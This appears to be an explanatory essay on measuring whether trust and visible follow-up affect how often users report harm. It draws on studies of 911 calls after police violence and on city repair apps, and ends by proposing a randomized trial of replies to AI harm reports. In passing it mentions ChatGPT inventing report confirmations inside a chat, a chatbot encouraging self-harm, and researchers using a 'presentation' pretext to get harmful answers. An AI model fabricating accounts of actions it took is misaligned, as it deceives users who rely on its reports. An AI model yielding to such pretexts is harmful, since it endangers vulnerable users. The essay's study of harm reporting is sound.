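Most of the gamers who distrusted a reporting system kept using it, so what people say about trust may be a poor guide to whether they report. *Police Violence and Citizen Crime Reporting in the Black Community* (Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk, 2016) cites a survey about the American police that shows a similar gap between trust and willingness to report. Only 35% of Black respondents expected the police to take a burglary complaint seriously, compared with 60% of white respondents, but 93% of Black respondents and 90% of white respondents said they would call the police.

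Even those answers describe only what people think they would do. To find out whether reputation and visible follow-up affect reporting, researchers need records of actual reports and a rough estimate of how much harm there was to report.

### Why a count of reports misleads

The number of reports equals the number of harmful events multiplied by the reporting rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot gives 1,000 harmful answers in January and users report 50 of them, a rate of 5%. In June the developer receives 100 reports. The chatbot may have given 2,000 harmful answers while users still reported 5%, or it may have given 1,000 again while users reported 10%, because they trusted the company more or because the company had moved the report button to a better place.

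A developer that counts harmful answers separately from user reports can tell whether harm has become more common or users have become more likely to report it. To tell whether trust made users more likely to report, it also has to keep the report button the same while trust changes.

Making it easier to report problems can greatly increase the number of reports. In 2015 Boston redesigned the app that residents use to report potholes, broken streetlights and similar problems. Data-Smart City Solutions, a Harvard website about city government, calculates that requests from one neighbourhood, Jamaica Plain, rose by 234.5%. Some of these requests may have replaced phone calls. The streets are unlikely to have become three times worse, so the total number of requests alone could be a misleading measure of their condition.

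A falling count can also be misleading. Activision says in Call of Duty's progress report that social media mentions of disruptive gameplay fell by 46% in early 2025 compared with the previous five months, and concludes that fewer players were seeing bad behaviour. The drop could also have other causes. Black Ops 6 came out in October 2024, so the earlier months probably included the launch, when players had more to say about the game in general. Players may also have grown tired of complaining.

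### Emergency calls after a beating in Milwaukee

The best-known studies of reputation and reporting concern calls to 911, the American emergency number. In October 2004, off-duty police officers in Milwaukee beat Frank Jude, an unarmed Black man. Doctors photographed his injuries because there were too many to describe in writing. The public learned of the beating on 6 February 2005, when the *Milwaukee Journal Sentinel* put the story and one of the photographs on its front page.

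Desmond and colleagues used a design called an interrupted time series. They used the calls before that date to estimate how many calls residents would have made if the story had never come out, then compared that estimate with the actual number. They counted weekly calls about crime in 596 small areas of the city and adjusted for season, neighbourhood characteristics and recorded crime.

Residents made about 110,000 calls over the following year, an estimated 22,200 (roughly one-sixth) fewer than expected. Black neighbourhoods accounted for 56% of the shortfall. Calls about car accidents did not fall, so people hadn't simply stopped using the number.

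The researchers also looked at three other cases of police violence against unarmed Black men. Calls in Milwaukee fell after the newspaper reported another local beating in 2007, and after New York police killed Sean Bell in 2006. Calls rose after a transit officer killed Oscar Grant in Oakland in 2009. The researchers thought this rise might reflect changes in Milwaukee during the recession.

Zoorob (2020), in *Do Police Brutality Stories Reduce 911 Calls?*, reanalysed the Jude data and found that the result depended on one unusual week, the last in the data, 47 weeks after the story. Desmond and colleagues had fitted a curve to the calls, and an extreme value at the end of a curve can shift a long stretch of it. When Zoorob left out that week, the story had no statistically significant effect on calls. Zoorob also found no decline in Black neighbourhoods, white neighbourhoods or the city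 as a whole when using methods that focused on the weeks around the story.

Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk (2020) agreed in their reply, *Evidence of the Effect of Police Violence on Citizen Crime Reporting*, that the week needed scrutiny, and they dropped it. But they argued that a steady number of calls could still hide a fall in reporting. The story came out in February, when crime is at its lowest. Recorded crime then rose as the weather warmed, while calls stayed much the same, so people seemed to be making fewer calls per crime. After adjusting for temperature, they again found a decline, but calls returned to the expected level within a few months, compared with more than a year in the original analysis.

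So the dispute is largely about what to compare the calls with. Recorded crime is an awkward choice because police learn of many crimes from the public. If residents stop reporting burglaries, recorded burglaries fall too, and the comparison hides part of the drop in reporting. Desmond and colleagues point out that this would make their estimate too small. But the effect appears or vanishes depending on the model, which makes it weak support for a claim about reputation, even if including the missing crimes would have strengthened it.

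### Counting gunshots as well as calls

Many American cities have microphones on buildings that detect and locate gunfire. They record shots whether or not anyone calls the police, so researchers can count at least one kind of crime without relying on reports.

Ang, Bencsik and colleagues (2025, *Community Engagement with Law Enforcement after High-Profile Acts of Police Violence*) used these sensors to study what happened after Minneapolis police officer Derek Chauvin murdered George Floyd in May 2020. They divided the number of 911 calls by the number of detected gunshots in the parts of 13 cities that had sensors. Their 2020 data included 12.1 million calls and 55,523 shots.

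In early 2020, even before the murder, cities where more people disliked the police had fewer calls per gunshot. Calls per resident had almost no relationship with opinion of the police, so a researcher who measured trust by the number of calls alone would have missed the link.

After the murder, calls per gunshot fell by more than half and stayed low for the rest of the year. Detected gunshots more than doubled in the following weeks, while calls fell by nearly a quarter. Ang and colleagues interpret this as people becoming less willing to involve the police. They found similar falls in mostly white, mostly Black and mostly Hispanic areas.

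The size of the fall is open to question because most emergency calls are not about gunfire. If the number of gunshots doubles and people keep calling as before about burglaries and fights, calls per gunshot fall by half, although nobody has become less willing to call. Dale Lehman raised this problem with an early draft in a blog post, *Police violence reduces civilian cooperation and engagement with law enforcement*. He noted that calls mentioning "shots fired" rose after the murder, though by less than gunshots did, and complained that the researchers had not shared their data.

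Calls per gunshot is a fairer measure. Ang and colleagues found that it fell by 0.23, from an average of about one, so the decline was closer to a fifth than a half. Distrust may not explain all of that decline either. People who live where gunfire is most common tend to report a smaller share of it, perhaps because they get used to the sound, and in the summer of 2020 many people were hearing much more gunfire.

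The sensors also make mistakes. They catch at least 80% of gunshots but can register fireworks as gunfire, and people set off many fireworks that summer. As a check, the researchers compared calls with gun deaths and injuries, which are hard to miscount, and found an even larger fall. This comparison doesn't solve the problem of unrelated calls, however.

The researchers also used a large national survey that asks crime victims whether they told the police and, if not, why. Over the whole period, an average of about 8% of incidents went unreported mainly because of mistrust. This share was about 1.5 percentage points higher after the murder than before it. The share that went unreported because the matter was private or minor did not change.

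This is probably the most relevant result for harm reports. The survey's category of mistrust included people who thought the police would be ineffective, thought the police would not consider the crime important, or feared harassment. The first two beliefs are forms of low expectancy, which the gamers also expressed when they said that reporting didn't work. A rise of 1.5 percentage points means that about 15 more of every 1,000 crimes go unreported because of mistrust. That is a real loss, but much smaller than you would expect from a halving of calls per gunshot.

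Brantingham, Mohler and MacDonald (2022), in *Changes in public–police cooperation following the murder of George Floyd*, compared only the number of calls in the weeks before and after the murder. Calls about violent crime, property crime and disorder all rose briefly in New York, while calls about disorder fell briefly in Los Angeles. New York is also one of the cities where Ang and colleagues found that calls per gunshot fell by nearly half, so the two methods suggest opposite conclusions about New York.

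Brantingham and colleagues suggest that people who distrust the police might still call them because they have no alternative, for example when a burglar is in the house. In the United States, Black victims of crime tend to report it more often than white victims, although Black communities have more reason to distrust the police.

AI users can usually leave the product, warn other people online or tell a journalist, so a bad reputation might discourage them from reporting to the developer more than it discourages people from calling the police. But distrust could matter more for the police than for a chatbot company, because a caller who distrusts the police may fear that officers will hurt someone. Few AI users have to worry that a harm report will put anyone in physical danger.

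How much an incident damages reputation may also depend on how many people hear about it. In a 2023 draft, Ang and colleagues found no fall in calls per gunshot after five less publicised police killings. They also found that calls did not recover after a jury convicted Chauvin in April 2021, a verdict that more than 23 million Americans watched live. If AI companies are like the police in this respect, a developer that mishandles one notorious case could lose reports for a long time, and one well-publicised apology might not bring them back.

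### Reports after a repair

Researchers have tested the effect of follow-up better in city services than in AI or games. FixMyStreet, a British website, forwards people's reports of potholes, dumped rubbish and broken street lights to their local council. In *The Effect of Bureaucratic Responsiveness on Citizen Participation*, Sjoberg, Mellon and Peixoto (2017) studied almost 400,000 reports that about 155,000 people sent between 2007 and 2013. More than half of these people sent only one report.

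The researchers started from the same calculation as the earlier example about gamers, so they expected a successful first report to make a second one more likely.

An estimated 18.2% of people reported again within a year if someone marked their first problem as fixed within 35 days, compared with 11.6% otherwise. The first group was therefore 57% more likely to report again.

The simple comparison showed an even larger difference, 24.1% against 13.6%. But it included people who had returned to the website to mark their own problem as fixed, and people that conscientious are likely to report again anyway. The researchers therefore left them out and counted only repairs that the council or another user had recorded. They also adjusted for the date, the council and whether the person had attached a photo, which is a sign of enthusiasm.

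Sjoberg and colleagues do not claim to have proved that repairs cause people to report again. People who write clear reports may get faster repairs and also be keener to report. The effect on how many reports people went on to send was smaller than the effect on whether they sent a second one. Even after a successful first report, more than four in five people did not report again in the period studied, though many may have had nothing to report.

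When a street light is repaired, the resident who reported it gets her light back and also learns that her report worked, even if nobody writes to her. To study the effect of follow-up separately, researchers need to compare people who all get the repair but see different evidence of it.

In 2014, Boston's app for service requests began to let city workers send residents a photograph of the finished job. The city already notified residents when it closed their cases, but some now also received a picture of the cleared pavement or filled pothole. According to *Surfacing the Submerged State*, people who received photographs submitted 60% more requests over the next 13 months than those who did not, and in 38% more categories. In an earlier draft of the paper, the increase was largest among people who had already found the city moderately good at dealing with their requests.

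The city did not assign photographs at random. People received one if the team that did the job posted it, and teams that post photographs may also do better work. The researchers compared the same people before and after their first photograph, which helps, but the quality of the work could still have changed. They also had no separate count of the potholes people walked past, so they could not calculate a reporting rate.

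Still, a 60% increase is large, and it suggests that people respond to proof that somebody has acted, even when they have already been notified that the case is closed. An AI developer needs such proof more than a city does, because a resident can go and look at the pothole, but the mother who reported her son's chatbot has no safe way to check whether it still encourages self-harm.

There is little evidence from games, considering how many reports players send. Neither ADL nor Activision gives figures on whether players who receive updates report more often. A game company could easily find out, because it already has the reports, the chat logs and millions of players.

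No published trial or before-and-after study appears to have tested whether better replies to reports about an AI product make users more likely to report the next harmful answer. The city studies are a reason to expect some increase, but a developer can't use them to estimate its size, because a person who reports a pothole has a clear problem, has little to be embarrassed about and isn't complaining about a product.

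### What a developer could show the person who reported

A developer can show its follow-up in several ways, and each has its own risk. The messages in this table are invented examples.

| Follow-up | What the developer could write | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | "We have your report. Your reference number is 4821." | The sender assumes that a person will read it |
| Status | "A reviewer opened your report on 3 June." | The status stays the same for months |
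| Decision | "This answer broke our rules on self-harm." | The message exposes private information or becomes evidence in a lawsuit |
| Fix | "We changed the model and tested it on conversations like yours." | The details help someone get around the new safeguard |
| Published totals | "We received 12,000 harm reports this quarter and made 40 changes." | Readers take a high number of reports as proof of a dangerous product |

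A receipt is the easiest follow-up to provide because software can send it at once. But a warm receipt with no further response may do more damage than a plain one, since the user will remember the promise. The developer could reduce this risk by stating whether a person will read the report and when to expect the next message. The receipt should also come by email or on a separate page in the app, because ChatGPT invented a series of confirmations for Allan Brooks inside the chat.

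A status page lets people check progress without writing again, but it also shows them how slow the company is. *Surfacing the Submerged State* tested a similar problem by randomly assigning 125 Boston residents to one of three versions of a website about city repairs. The first gave only totals. The second added a map of requests that residents had recently made and the city had recently closed, and people who saw it trusted the government more, by about a third of a standard deviation. The third also showed the large backlog of unresolved requests. This seemed to remove most of the gain, but trust was no lower than among people who saw only totals.

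The participants were young (23 on average), and the experiment measured their opinions of government, not whether they reported anything. The evidence for the effect of the backlog was also fairly weak. Still, a developer with a long backlog has some reason to disclose it, since showing nothing did not earn more trust in the experiment.

A message telling Brooks what the company had decided would have been the most useful to him, but it is also the kind a company's lawyers are likely to worry about most. A developer could say "this answer broke our rules" without conceding that the answer caused an injury. A court might still treat the message as evidence, but if the company has already decided to change the model, its internal records probably contain much more damaging statements than a short email would.

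Privacy can be a problem even when the report is only about the sender's own conversation. A teenager may share an email account with a parent, and if a woman reports that a partner used a chatbot to threaten her, someone else may read her messages. The form could ask how to contact the sender safely, and replies could leave the details out of the subject line.

A message about a fix has to be specific enough to believe without showing people how to get around the fix. If OpenAI announced that it had blocked the "presentation" excuse that CCDH's researchers used, someone could try "school play" instead. It would be safer to describe the result, for example that the model gave a harmful answer in 30 of 100 test conversations before the change and in 2 of 100 afterwards. This also avoids promising that the harm will never happen again, which no developer can guarantee.

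Published totals of harm reports reach people who have never reported anything, so they may improve a company's reputation more than private replies do. But they can also make a company look worse because it makes reporting easier. Suppose one developer has a prominent report button and receives 10,000 harm reports, while a rival hides its form and receives 500. A newspaper could easily conclude that the first product is 20 times as dangerous, which would give the first developer a reason to hide its button too. Publishing the number of users and an estimate of how many answers were harmful alongside the reports would make this mistake less likely. The company would also need to combine very small categories, because an entry such as "one death in a named town in March" may identify a family.

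### A trial that could measure the effect

A developer could test whether follow-up affects reporting by randomly choosing which messages people receive after they report harm. Suppose 20,000 people report a harmful answer for the first time. The developer investigates every report in the same way and keeps the report button the same for everyone. Half of the people get only a receipt, and the other half get a receipt, a status update and a decision within two weeks. For the next six months, the developer uses software to look for harmful answers in both groups' conversations and counts how many of those answers each group reports.

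These results are invented:

| | Receipt only | Receipt, status and decision |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful answers the software detects | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| Detected answers that people report | 400 | 600 |
| Reporting rate | 8% | 10% |

The number of reports rises by half, from 400 to 600, but the reporting rate rises by only a quarter, from 8% to 10%. The rest of the increase comes from extra harmful answers. In this example, the model is no worse for the second group, but fewer people in that group leave after their first bad experience, so they have more conversations in which something could go wrong.

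A developer should therefore publish both figures. The number of reports per person (4 and 6 per 100) is the fairest comparison between the groups, because people were assigned to them at random. The reporting rate is useful for explaining the result, but it is easier to misread. If better follow-up persuades sceptical users to stay, the second group will contain more sceptics, who may report a smaller share of the harm they see. The rate could then stay at 8% even though follow-up made everyone more likely to report.

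If the software finds the same share of harmful answers in each group, say 80%, it will underestimate the harm by the same proportion in both, and the comparison will still be fair. But it must not use people's reports to decide which answers were harmful. If it did, a group that reported more would also appear to have suffered more harm, hiding some of the effect on reporting. People who don't know which group a conversation came from should check a sample of flagged and unflagged answers.

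Software and users may also detect different problems. In Jamaica Plain, Data-Smart City Solutions compared about 187,000 reports from residents with nearly 5,000 problems detected by computer vision, and concluded that a city needs both. A chatbot user might report humiliating treatment that the software classifies as polite. The developer should count such reports separately rather than discard them, because a message that encourages people to report harm the software misses would be especially valuable.

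Interviews would help to explain the numbers. Vital City's *Revealing Hidden Signals in City Hotline Data* describes advice from researchers at the Bloomberg Center for Cities to combine call records with interviews and observation. The most useful people to interview would be users who received an answer the software flagged as harmful and did not report it. Some may not have thought the answer harmful, and others may have looked for the report button and not found it. The developer would need to approach these users carefully, since it would be asking about a conversation they may have chosen not to mention.

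The trial would have to exclude people who report an immediate danger, because random assignment should not delay a reply to them. Staff would handle those cases first. The group with less follow-up would still have to receive any reply the law requires. The developer would also have to get people's consent to scan their conversations for research, or at least tell them clearly about it, so the participants might be more trusting than other users.

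This design can measure whether people report again, but not whether a bad reputation stops them from reporting in the first place, because everyone in it has already sent a report. A second trial could address this by choosing ordinary users at random and showing some of them a short, truthful notice about what the company did with last month's reports.

A notice about the results of past reports would also remind users that they can report harm, which could raise the number of reports without changing anyone's trust. The comparison group should therefore see a notice of the same length that shows the report button but leaves out the results. If users who read about the results report a larger share of harmful answers, the difference probably comes from what they now believe about the company. If both groups report at the same rate, but more than users who saw no notice, that would support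 the view that access matters most.

The size of the trial depends on how common the harm is. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the reporting rate from 8% to 10%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the developer needs about

7.84 × (0.08 × 0.92 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ 0.02² ≈ 3,200

harmful answers in each group. It would need more if a few people accounted for many of them, since one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. A large developer could still finish the trial within months.

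Testing whether follow-up changes the reporting of serious incidents would take a much larger trial. If one person in 10,000 has a serious incident during the six months, the trial would need 32 million people in each group to collect 3,200 serious incidents per group, and all of those people must have already reported something. If follow-up had a far larger effect and raised the reporting rate for serious incidents from 40% to 60%, about 94 incidents per group would be enough, but that would still take about 940,000 people in each.

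No companion app with a few million users could run such a trial alone. Several developers could pool their results if they agreed on what counts as a serious incident and used the same messages. The trial of notices would be easier to enlarge than the trial of replies because it can include people who have never reported anything. ChatGPT alone has about 900 million users a week. Software would still miss some of the most serious cases, such as a suicide after the user has closed the app, so researchers would need to learn of them from families or hospitals.
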